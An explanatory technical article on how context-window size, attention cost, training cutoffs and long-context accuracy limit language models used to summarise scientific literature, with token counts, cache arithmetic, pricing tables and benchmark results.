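# How context limits and fixed training knowledge constrain language models that summarise scientific literature

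## Tokens, context windows and training cutoffs

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program predicts well on an enormous body of existing writing, including published science. Researchers use models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to summarise papers, draft literature reviews and answer questions about what a field has established.

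A language model can process only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and its training data stops at a date called the training cutoff. A window that is too small keeps papers out of the model's input, while an old cutoff keeps newer papers out of its training data. A model can also make errors that neither limit explains, such as misstating a short paper when it has the full text and its training data covered the subject well.

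### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. Capitalisation and spacing can change the number, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all have different numbers, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains. Common words are often a single token, while rarer words split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook ran an American English word list through a tokenizer and found that 6,015 words took one token, 37,012 took two and 26,283 took three. The most was eight, for "netzahualcoyotl". Ordinary English usually comes to roughly 1,300 tokens per 1,000 words, the figure that Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) give life scientists in *A practical risk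 framework for large language model use*. Scientific prose uses many rare words, so it can need more tokens per word.

From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The patients received a daily", the token for "dose" gets a high probability and the one for "giraffe" a tiny one. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. A 300-word summary takes about 400 rounds of this. Each round computes one quantity:

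P(next token | tokens so far, weights)

The weights are the numbers that developers set during training. Training repeatedly runs real text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next a little more probable. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every user and every question until the developer releases a new version.

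In that expression, the context window limits the number of tokens so far, and the training cutoff limits how recent the information in the weights can be. A fact about a paper can enter a summary only through those tokens or the weights, unless the model guesses it correctly.

### The context window

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at one time, counting input and output together unless the provider counts them separately. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. In a summarising task the papers fill most of the window, but standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, images, search results and the answer itself also take up room. Many recent models also generate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens count even when the user never sees them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000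 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

Text outside the window has no effect on the output. Whether the user notices depends on the software. A program that sends Claude an over-long input gets the error message "prompt is too long". A chat interface may instead drop the oldest messages to make room, so a paper pasted in at the start of a long conversation can end up outside the window while the conversation continues as before.

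OpenAI suggests shortening input that is too large, dividing it into parts or summarising it beforehand. Shortening and summarising remove detail before the model starts. Dividing keeps the detail, but the model can no longer process papers from different parts together in a single pass. Even when the input fits, the model may not use all of it well. Sharpton and colleagues warn that models attend unevenly across long inputs, so the effective context length, the length up to which a model still performs a given task well, is often shorter than the context window.

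### Learned knowledge and the training cutoff

Learned knowledge is the information a model can produce from its weights alone. When a user asks a closed-book question, one with no documents supplied, the whole answer depends on this knowledge.

A model's training cutoff, which developers often call the "knowledge cutoff", is the declared date after which its training data contains nothing. OpenAI declares a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. A finding that first appeared in May 2026 is therefore absent from the model's weights, and rewording the question will not retrieve it. The model may still produce an answer. Sharpton and colleagues explain that models can generate plausible responses about later developments rather than acknowledge ignorance, because producing plausible text is the same operation in both cases.

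A model's declared training cutoff is best treated as an outer bound, because its knowledge of a given subject can end earlier. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, while a comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists Haiku 4.5's knowledge as most reliable through February 2025.

When a paper is supplied in the prompt, a reader can check the summary against it line by line. Learned knowledge cannot be checked this way because models encode it across their weights with no traceable path to a citation, as Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar (2026) point out in *Beyond text*. Learned knowledge is, however, present in every conversation, whereas supplied text lasts only as long as it stays in the context window.

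When a language model summarises a paper, it draws on both the text in its context window and what it learned in training. Suppose a user supplies a paper on a blood-pressure drug, and the model writes that the drug lowers the risk of stroke. That claim may come from the paper's results or from hundreds of articles about similar drugs in the training data, and it would read the same either way. According to Sharpton and colleagues, one characteristic failure of these systems is to attribute findings to a paper that never reported them.

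Web search is a form of retrieval, which finds relevant text and places it in the context window without changing the model's weights. Many assistants now have search switched on by default, so a user may not know whether the model answered from retrieved text or from its training alone.

### Why one limit does not fix the other

Newer models tend to have both larger context windows and later training cutoffs, but a later cutoff does not always come with a larger window. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed four models, all with a window of one million tokens and a cutoff of June 2026. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), however, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of two million tokens and a cutoff of November 2023, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a window of one million tokens and a cutoff of January 2025.

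If a clinical trial's results first came out in June 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cannot report them unless the prompt includes them, despite its two-million-token context window. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be able to report them from memory, because they came out during its training period. However, a folder of 180 papers at 8,000 tokens each totals 1.44 million tokens, which fits in Gemini 1.5 Pro's window but exceeds Gemini 2.5 Pro's, regardless of training cutoff.

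Pasting the trial report into the older model's prompt solves the problem for that one report, but the user could do this only because they already knew the report existed.

### Three tasks

People use "summarising the literature" for at least three jobs, and the limits bear on them unequally.

When a model summarises one long paper, the text is in the prompt and must fit in the context window. This is now seldom a problem for journal articles, since an article of 8,000 tokens takes up less than one per cent of a million-token window. *Mining for Species, Locations, Habitats, and Ecosystems from Scientific Papers* (2025) reports on 2,834 full texts about invasive species, and even the longest, at 123,958 tokens, would fit easily. A long book or a trial report with all its appendices may not. The training cutoff matters less here because the facts to summarise are in the prompt, but it still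 affects interpretation. A model may poorly explain a technique invented after its cutoff, and its weights give it no basis for judging a paper's claim to be the first to show something.

Synthesising many papers takes up far more of the context window than summarising one. Each added paper lengthens the text, and a useful synthesis compares findings, so the model needs them together. Past a certain number of papers, a person or program has to select or condense the material. If the user has assembled an up-to-date set of papers, the training cutoff matters mostly for background knowledge.

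Both limits apply when a user asks a model for the current position of a field, such as the treatment specialists now recommend for a disease, without supplying a fixed set of documents. A model answering from its training alone describes the field as it stood at or before the cutoff, even though it writes in the present tense. Supplying recent papers reduces this problem, but someone must find the right ones, and there are usually more candidates than the context window can hold.

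### How many papers fit

At three-quarters of a word per token, a 6,000-word paper is 8,000 tokens long, so a context window of one million tokens holds 125 such papers.

That figure assumes a fairly short paper in ordinary English, no images, and a context window with nothing else in it and no space reserved for the answer. GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens alone reduces it to 115.

A length of 6,000 words is on the low side for a research article, unless the references are removed first. In *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026) counted the words in 109,393 research articles from *PLOS ONE*, a large multidisciplinary journal. Including reference lists, the 2025 average was 7,680 words where the first author worked in a mainly English-speaking country and 7,238 words elsewhere.

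The number of words per token also depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens holds about 555,000 words with the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 750,000 with earlier ones, so a context window of the same size in tokens holds about a quarter less text.

Token counts from real collections vary widely. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 180 of the 256,227 AI papers behind *InsightPro*, their database of findings, and estimated that the whole set contains about 4.2 billion tokens, or some 16,400 per paper. A sample of 100 papers from *Africa-Papers* (2026), a multilingual collection with much French, Arabic and Portuguese, had a similar average token count but averaged only 7,745 words per paper. That is 2.2 tokens per word, well above the English rule of thumb.

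| Basis of the estimate | Tokens per paper | Papers in one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion biology, mean of 2,834 papers | 7,667 | 130 |
| 6,000 words at 0.75 words per token | 8,000 | 125 |
| *PLOS ONE* articles of 2025 at 0.75 words per token | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 6,000 words on Anthropic's newer tokenizer | about 10,800 | 92 |
| AI papers, from Liu and colleagues | about 16,400 | 61 |
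| Multilingual sample, from *Africa-Papers* | 17,214 | 58 |

For technical fields, 60 papers is a safer planning figure than 125. A request can also reach other limits before the token limit. Anthropic accepts at most 600 images or PDF pages in one request to its million-token models. Papers in the *Africa-Papers* sample average 20 pages, so a request can hold about 30 of them, regardless of their token count.

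PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical literature, added 1,714,780 citations in the 2022 fiscal year and 1,567,478 in 2023, the latest year in the Library's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics*. The 2023 total is about 4,300 a day. At 8,000 tokens each, a day's additions would come to about 34 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 34 times. Venkatesh and colleagues give a lower figure of about 2,700 articles a day, or 22 million tokens, but that is roughly one million divided by 365, and they describe PubMed's growth as "more than a million" entries a year.

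Even the corrected number is hypothetical, because it assumes that every PubMed entry is a full-length paper that anyone can obtain. Some entries are letters or editorials, and full text is often unavailable. The invasion-biology project found 12,636 of its papers in an open search engine's database, but only 2,834 of them came with full text. Abstracts are much shorter, averaging 235 tokens in that collection. At that length, one day of PubMed's abstracts would total about a million tokens, which would fill one context window.

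Few people need to summarise all of biomedicine, but even the papers on a single research topic can exceed a model's context window. Liu and colleagues estimate that the 1,063 papers in their database on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one, amount to 15.9 million tokens. They used a language model to condense these papers into 366 short entries on findings and open problems, each with links to its sources. The entries total 116,331 tokens, about 12 per cent of a million-token window, but readers have to return to the papers for any detail the entries omit.

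## Why context windows are finite and how they have grown

A context window would have to be about sixteen times the usual million tokens to hold every paper on knowledge distillation in that database. Developers cannot simply enlarge the window, because every extra token adds computation and takes up memory on the chips that run the model, and a model performs badly at lengths its training never covered. Engineers have found ways around each of these obstacles, but these methods usually lose some detail.

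### What attention computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer handles each token separately, but a step called attention moves information between tokens. Attention allows the word "they" in a discussion section to take its meaning from "the placebo group" a few sentences earlier.

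Within a layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three grids of weights to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what a token has to offer, and the value carries the content. For each token, the model then takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token so far, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token.
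2. It divides the scores by a constant and converts them into positive shares that add up to one.
3. It adds together the values of all those tokens, each multiplied by its share.

In symbols, for the token at position t, with s and r running from 1 to t and d the length of a key:

output(t) = Σₛ share(t, s) × value(s)

share(t, s) = exp(query(t) · key(s) / √d) / Σᵣ exp(query(t) · key(r) / √d)

Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel with different weights, and each parallel copy is called a head.

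In attention, the tenth token needs ten comparisons and the thousandth needs a thousand, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2, or about half of n squared. Doubling the number of tokens therefore quadruples attention's work, as Dotson (2026) notes in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*. One paper of 8,000 tokens takes about 32 million comparisons per head. A single prompt containing 125 such papers takes 500 billion, about 15,600 times as many, while reading the same papers one at a time would take only four billion. The other 99 per cent of the comparisons in the combined prompt link tokens in different papers, which lets a model compare one trial's dose with another's.

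For short inputs, though, attention is a small part of the computation. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose architecture is public, has 70 billion weights arranged in 80 layers, with 64 heads per layer and keys of 128 numbers. Applying the weights to one token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion, however long the text is. Attention takes another 2.6 million operations for each pair of tokens (four for each of 128 numbers, in 64 heads, in 80 layers). Over the whole text, the two totals are equal at about 107,000 tokens, or 13 papers. Doubling the input roughly doubles the computation when the text is well below that length, and nearly quadruples it when the text is far above it.

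### The key-value cache

A model writes its summary one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These do not change as the text grows, because no token attends to later ones, so the software computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess all the papers for every token of the summary.

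The size of the cache follows from the architecture:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head dimension of 128, and normally stores each number in two bytes. Each head stores one key and one value per token, so a token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, compared with perhaps four bytes as plain text.

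| Input length in tokens | Comparisons per head | Attention work relative to all other work | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (one paper) | 32 million | 0.07 times | 2.6 GB |
| 128,000 | 8 billion | 1.2 times | 42 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 9 times | 328 GB |
| 4,000,000 | 8 trillion | 37 times | 1,311 GB |

The two rows with the longest contexts are hypothetical, since Llama 3.1's window is 131,072 tokens. At a million tokens, the cache would be more than twice the size of the model, whose weights occupy 140 GB. An Nvidia A800, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), has 80 GB of memory, so the weights and one full cache would need at least six of them. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache for their own documents. The GPUs also have to read the entire cache for every token they generate, which makes writing the summary slower, as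 well as reading the papers.

These figures already include a large memory saving from grouped-query attention. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by eight heads. If every head kept its own keys and values, the cache for a million tokens would be 2.6 terabytes. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the shared cache, with some loss of precision.

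### Positions outside the training range

Attention as described so far does not account for word order. "Drug A outperformed drug B" and "drug B outperformed drug A" contain the same words and would yield the same set of keys and values in the first layer. Models therefore need to encode position, and many use rotary position encoding (RoPE).

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a flat surface, and rotates the point around the centre by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, the two rotations partly cancel, and what remains depends only on how far apart the tokens are. Each pair rotates at its own speed:

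angle of pair i at position m = m × b^(−2i/d)

Here i counts from zero, d is again the length of a key, and b is a constant called the base, traditionally 10,000. With keys of 128 numbers, the fastest pair completes a full turn about every six tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000.

Suppose developers train such a model only on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. During training, the fast pairs go through every angle many times, but the slowest pair never turns by more than 53 degrees. If a user then supplies 40,000 tokens, the slowest pair reaches 265 degrees, and training has never adjusted the weights for scores computed at such angles. The model still produces text, but its scores for distant tokens can be badly wrong.

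One remedy is to divide all positions by a constant. To stretch the range from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the developer divides by four, so that token 32,000 gets the angles that token 8,000 had before. Every angle then falls within the range used in training, but neighbouring tokens differ by only a quarter as much, which makes their order harder to distinguish. Developers usually train the model a little further on long texts so that it adapts.

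Raising the base is gentler because it greatly slows the pairs that already rotate slowly and leaves the fastest pair unchanged. The Llama 3 models use a base of 500,000, so the slowest pair needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. Meta's published settings for Llama 3.1 combine both ideas. Pairs that need more than 8,192 tokens for a full turn rotate at one-eighth of their previous speed, pairs that need fewer than 2,048 keep their speed, and those in between get a blend of the two. Together with further training on long texts, these settings extended the context window from 8,192 tokens to 131,072.

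Rescaling corrects the angles, but a model learns to connect a method on page 2 with a result on page 900 only by training on long texts. Attention requires more computation as texts get longer, both in training and in use.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention can avoid most of this work by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, whereas the dense attention of the standard transformer compares it with all of them.

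In the simplest version, each token attends only to a fixed number of tokens just before it. With a span of 4,096, a million-token input needs about four billion comparisons per head instead of 500 billion. The drawback for a literature review is that a result in the ninetieth paper cannot be compared directly with one in the third. Developers often mix such layers with dense ones.

Other designs choose tokens by content. The model runs a quick, rough comparison to find promising earlier positions and applies full attention only to those. This comparison can still require a lot of computation. In DSA, the version developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, it scores every earlier token, so the computation needed for selection grows with the square of the length, though each score takes much less computation than full attention.

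Subquadratic, a company founded on this problem, claims to have removed the squared term from both steps. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announces a model with a window of four million tokens and reports a median wait before the first token of an answer of 10.28 seconds for one million input tokens and 45.00 seconds for four million. The wait is therefore 4.38 times as long for four times the text, which is close to linear growth. A dense model with the proportions of Llama 3.1 70B would take about 15 times as long. These are the company's own measurements at two lengths. Waiting time also depends on hardware, so a provider can hide some of the extra work by spreading longer prompts over more chips.

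Subquadratic's count of arithmetic operations does not depend on hardware. The company puts the work of one attention layer at 23 times less than dense attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at four million. That advantage grew 25-fold between the two lengths. If the work per token never changed, as the company says, it would have grown about 31-fold, in proportion to the length of the text. Savant's attention work per token must therefore rise by roughly a fifth to a quarter over that range, far less than the 31-fold rise for dense attention.

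More than one company reports large savings in computation. The Chinese developer MiniMax says that its M3 model needs a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token at a context length of one million tokens, according to the Japanese news site らぼまる in *MiniMax M3、公開 初の1Mコンテキスト統合* (2026).

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. Models such as RWKV and DeltaNet fold each new token into a summary of fixed size, so memory use and computation per token do not increase with the length of the text. But a fixed number of values cannot hold an unlimited amount of text, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MSA* that the loss of information becomes severe at extreme lengths. This is a serious weakness for scientific papers, because the model has to select which details to keep from one paper before it reaches later papers that make some of them important.

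### A separate memory for documents

Sparse attention reduces computation but does not by itself shrink the cache, because any earlier token may still be needed. Chen and colleagues propose Memory Sparse Attention, which compresses the cache and moves most of it off the GPUs. They built it on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

The model processes each document separately, before anyone asks a question. For every token, it computes the usual key and value, plus a routing key used only for searching. It then averages all three over blocks of 64 tokens, so each stored entry covers around 48 words. When a question arrives, the model compares it with every block's routing key, scores each document by its best-matching block, and selects the 16 documents with the highest scores. Only their compressed keys and values enter the attention calculation alongside the question. All of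 this happens in the upper half of the layers, because the lower layers were poor at identifying relevant documents.

Position numbers restart from zero in every document, so adding documents to the collection creates no positions that training did not cover. The question is numbered as if it followed 16 earlier items. Chen and colleagues trained the model on at most 64,000 tokens at a time and then ran it on 100 million. Its scores on a question-answering test fell by less than 9 per cent between 16,000 and 100 million tokens.

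The cache formula shows how much memory the compression saves. With three stored vectors instead of two, 18 layers, 8 heads, a dimension of 128, two bytes per number and one entry per 64 tokens, 100 million tokens take about 173 GB, close to the 169 GB that Chen and colleagues estimate. An ordinary cache for the same 36-layer model would need almost 15 terabytes. Even the compressed cache exceeds the 160 GB of memory on two A800 GPUs, so the system keeps only the routing keys, about 56 GB, on the GPUs. It stores the rest in the computer's ordinary memory until it is needed to answer a question.

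At 8,000 tokens per paper, 100 million tokens is 12,500 papers, or about three days of additions to PubMed. For each question, the model searches these papers and attends to only a few, whereas a dense model reads its whole window. This works well when the answer lies in a handful of papers, but much less well for a question such as "How many of these trials reported liver damage?", because every paper counts towards the answer.

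Averaging also loses detail. For harder questions, the model can name the documents it needs. The software then adds their original text to the prompt, and the model searches again with that text included. When Chen and colleagues stopped loading the original text in an earlier version of the model, its average score on four question-answering tests dropped from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5. The compressed entries are good enough for finding a paper, but the model still needs the paper itself to report a dose or a confidence interval correctly in a summary.

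### How windows have grown

OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, about a quarter of a short research article. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 with 8,192 tokens, enough for one such article but with almost no room for an answer, and GPT-4 Turbo raised the limit to 128,000 by November. GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens is about 500 times the size of GPT-3's. With dense attention, filling it would take about 260,000 times as many comparisons between tokens per attention head as filling GPT-3's.

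Growth has been uneven since 2024. Google offered two million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro that year, which is still more than most leading models accept. OpenAI reached about a million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, then returned to a smaller window in its next generation. GPT-5.2 had 400,000 tokens, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Subquadratic offered a 12-million-token window in May 2026, three times as large as Savant's in December. Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that customers needed time to get used to very large windows before the company expanded further. Developers evidently choose window sizes based on what they want to sell and support, as well as what their engineers can build.

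In late 2026, context windows usually hold about one million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that size for Anthropic's newest general model, and Anthropic gives the same figure for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember also has a one-million-token window. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limits as GPT-6 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry based on OpenAI's model page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1.05 million tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and Gemini 4 Neon has one million, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*.

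Two models have much larger windows. Savant's four-million-token window holds about 500 papers of 8,000 tokens each, or about 240 at the higher average length that Liu and colleagues found for AI papers. Mirendil states that its Fern 0.1 has a window of 10 million tokens, enough for 1,250 of the shorter papers or about 610 AI papers. That is still less than the 15.9 million tokens on knowledge distillation.

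### What a full window costs

Providers charge by the token, and some charge more per token once a prompt is long. For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, about 34 short papers, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half. The higher rates apply to the whole request, so one extra paper can raise the input cost from about $2.20 to $4.50.

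Anthropic used to have a similar surcharge. It charged roughly double for input and one and a half times for output on requests above 200,000 tokens, but abolished the surcharge for two of its models in 2026, according to *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing*. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* states that a request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000. Anthropic's price list for the later Mythos 5.1 also has a single rate for all lengths. Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

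Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists $3 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Neon and $4 for Argon, whose introductory price of $2 ended on November 30, 2026. TrustList found no length threshold for Neon. The table below assumes that Argon and Fable 5.2 have none either.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Prompt of 250,000 tokens | Prompt of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $2.00 | $14.40 |
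| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $2.00 | $7.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $1.00 | $3.60 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $0.75 | $2.70 |

Anthropic's newer tokenizer fits less text into each token, so a folder of papers can cost more to process on a Claude model than a comparison of token prices suggests.

A user who asks several questions about the same papers can avoid paying full price each time. The provider keeps the key-value cache after the first answer and reuses it if the new prompt starts with exactly the same text. (A change near the beginning would alter the keys and values of everything after it.) For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList lists $10 per million tokens to store the cache for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to read it, and the long-input surcharge doubles both. Ten questions about the same 900,000 tokens would cost about $24 in input charges, compared with $144 if the model processed the papers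 every time.

Whedon told Dotson that the enterprises Subquadratic works with typically limit themselves to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. Whedon has a commercial interest in selling a larger window, but Dotson gives a reason unrelated to price for staying below the maximum: models become less accurate as their windows fill up.

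## How well models use a long context

A model can accept a million tokens and still answer badly when given that many. In *HELM Long Context*, Stanford University's comparison of models on long inputs, Mai and Attia (2025) note that earlier long-context models failed even at finding one fact planted in the input. Researchers measure a model's effective context length by choosing a task and a pass mark, then lengthening the input until the model's score drops below the mark.

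A model's effective context length depends heavily on the pass mark. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested GLM 4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on questions about documents in its prompt. The model answered 93 per cent correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents, 86 per cent with 128,000 and 38 per cent with 200,000. Its effective context length is therefore at least 128,000 tokens if the pass mark is 85 per cent, but less than 128,000 if the pass mark is 90 per cent.

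Accuracy depends just as much on the task. At 32,000 tokens, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder 480B answered about 93 per cent of Roig's questions correctly, whether the answer lay in one document or in several. At 200,000 tokens, it correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about one document but only 61 per cent of those that combined several.

### From one sentence to a chain of facts

The simplest long-context task is finding a single sentence. In the standard test, called "needle in a haystack", the tester hides a known sentence in a long document about other subjects and asks the model for it. Chroma, a company that makes a database for retrieval systems, notes that recent models score almost perfectly on this test. However, the question typically shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can succeed by matching them. A scientist's question may share no words with the sentence that answers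 it. For example, the answer to "Does this drug harm the liver?" could be in a sentence about raised transaminases.

Finding several sentences is harder than finding one because each is another chance to miss. If a model finds any one relevant result 95 per cent of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds all of 20 results only 36 per cent of the time. To count the relevant results correctly, it must find them all and also tally them correctly.

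Answering a multi-hop question requires a chain of facts, each of which supplies the search term for the next. For example, one paper may name the cell line used in an experiment, a second may name the laboratory that supplied it, and a third may report contamination at that laboratory. The original question shares no wording with the third paper.

Mirendil reports that Fern 0.1, at its full context window of 10 million tokens, scores 100 per cent for finding one needle, 90 per cent for multi-key retrieval, where the model has to pick the right needle from many similar ones, and 45 per cent for multi-hop questions. Fern's effective context length could therefore be 10 million tokens for looking something up and much less for connecting facts. However, a model may answer multi-hop questions poorly at any length, so the 45 per cent does not show how much of the difficulty comes from length.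 杨 (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, reports that Mirendil has so far done only a basic check of Fern's long-context ability and will publish full results later.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, found similar gaps at up to 128,000 tokens. They hid labelled questions in unrelated documents, so that a model had to find a question before it could answer it. The best of their open-weight models, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, scored 74 per cent on basic retrieval, 47 per cent when the clues lay in several documents, and 32 per cent when it had to identify the right document from its other contents. The same model scored 60 per cent on multi-step calculation, which Xiao and colleagues rank as the most demanding skill, so the order of difficulty is not fixed.

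### Does the middle still get lost?

A single score for a whole text can hide differences in how well a model uses each part. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76 per cent of questions correctly when the document came first, 63 per cent when it came last and 54 per cent when it came tenth. It scored 56 per cent with no documents, so providing the answer in the middle of the set did not improve its score.

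It is unclear whether this effect persists in the leading models of 2026. It cannot be large on the simplest test, because a model that finds nearly every needle must also be finding the ones in the middle. The effect could be larger on harder tasks, but the newer benchmarks mostly don't measure it. Xiao and colleagues place their hidden questions at random positions, and *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores by task and length. A user who suspects a problem can reorder the papers and ask again.

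### ATLAS: 26 models at eight lengths

Researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese technology company Meituan released the ATLAS benchmark in May 2026. It has 6,438 test items covering eight abilities.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Identify the right one of eight look-alike items in a long text | 792 |
| Aggregation | Combine facts from distant parts of a text, for example by counting | 800 |
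| Reasoning | Follow links through a network given as a list of connections | 800 |
| Question answering | Pick out the passages that bear on a question | 800 |
| In-context learning | Classify a new example after a long series of labelled ones | 800 |
| Code | Answer questions about a software project or repair it | 1,043 |
| Memory | Recall details from a very long conversation | 800 |
| Holistic assessment | Answer analytical questions about realistic material | 603 |

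ATLAS omits open-ended summarisation because Huang and colleagues found no reliable way to score it. Word overlap with a reference summary is a weak measure of quality, and scores from a model acting as judge depend on the version of that model. ATLAS scores therefore do not measure how well a model writes literature reviews, although the question-answering test resembles one step in writing them, choosing the relevant passages from a large collection. HELM Long Context does include a summarisation task, ∞Bench En.Sum, among its five tasks.

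For every ability except holistic assessment, ATLAS tests models at 8,000 tokens, 16,000, 32,000 and so on, doubling up to a million. (The code tasks start at 32,000.) It plots a model's scores against length, joins the points with straight lines, measures the area under the curve and divides by the curve's width:

score = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓᵢ is one of the lengths, sᵢ is the model's score at that length, and ℓ₀ and ℓₙ are the shortest and longest lengths included. The result is the average height of the curve. Huang and colleagues calculate it twice, once up to 128,000 tokens and once up to a million. Each interval is twice as wide as the one before it, so long texts dominate the average. The formula gives these weights for a task tested at all eight lengths:

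| Length in tokens | Weight in the 8K–128K score | Weight in the 8K–1M score |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 3% | 0.4% |
| 16K | 10% | 1% |
| 32K | 20% | 2% |
| 64K | 40% | 5% |
| 128K | 27% | 9% |
| 256K | – | 19% |
| 512K | – | 38% |
| 1M | – | 25% |

The benchmark then averages the ability scores within three groups. The first group covers retrieval, aggregation and reasoning, the second covers the four applied tasks from question answering to memory, and the third is holistic assessment. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three averages (three divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so a single weak group lowers it sharply. For example, averages of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54.

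| Model | Overall score, 8K–128K | Overall score, 8K–1M | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |
| GLM-4.7 (non-reasoning) | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The mean relative loss across the 26 models was 24.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least and GLM-4.7 the most. These figures understate the effect of length, because the holistic tests use texts at their original lengths and contribute the same number to both scores. When those tests are excluded, Opus 4.6 lost 13 per cent on the first group of abilities and 12 per cent on the applied tasks, while GLM-4.7 lost 61 and 78 per cent respectively.

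These scores average results across a range of text lengths, so none of them measures accuracy at exactly one million tokens. GPT-5.2's retrieval score, for example, fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but the second number includes its good results on shorter texts. Without those, its average between 128,000 and one million tokens is about 42, and its score at one million could be lower still.

GPT-5.2 has a window of only 400,000 tokens. When a text exceeds a model's window, ATLAS cuts out the middle, so GPT-5.2 never received part of the material at the two longest lengths, which make up 63 per cent of the weight in its 8K–1M score. Its fall therefore reflects both a small window and a failure to use text inside the window, and the published score does not separate the two. The window limit matters less for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which accepts about a million tokens, but its retrieval score still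 dropped from 85.0 to 49.7.

Other abilities held up much better. GPT-5.2 scored 98.0 on in-context learning over the full range of input lengths, even with the middle of the longest inputs missing, probably because a model can do without many of the examples in a long labelled series. Missing text matters more in a literature review, since the deleted part may contain the only trial that found a serious side effect. But on question answering, which depends on finding particular passages, GPT-5.2 fell from 74.9 to 30.5.

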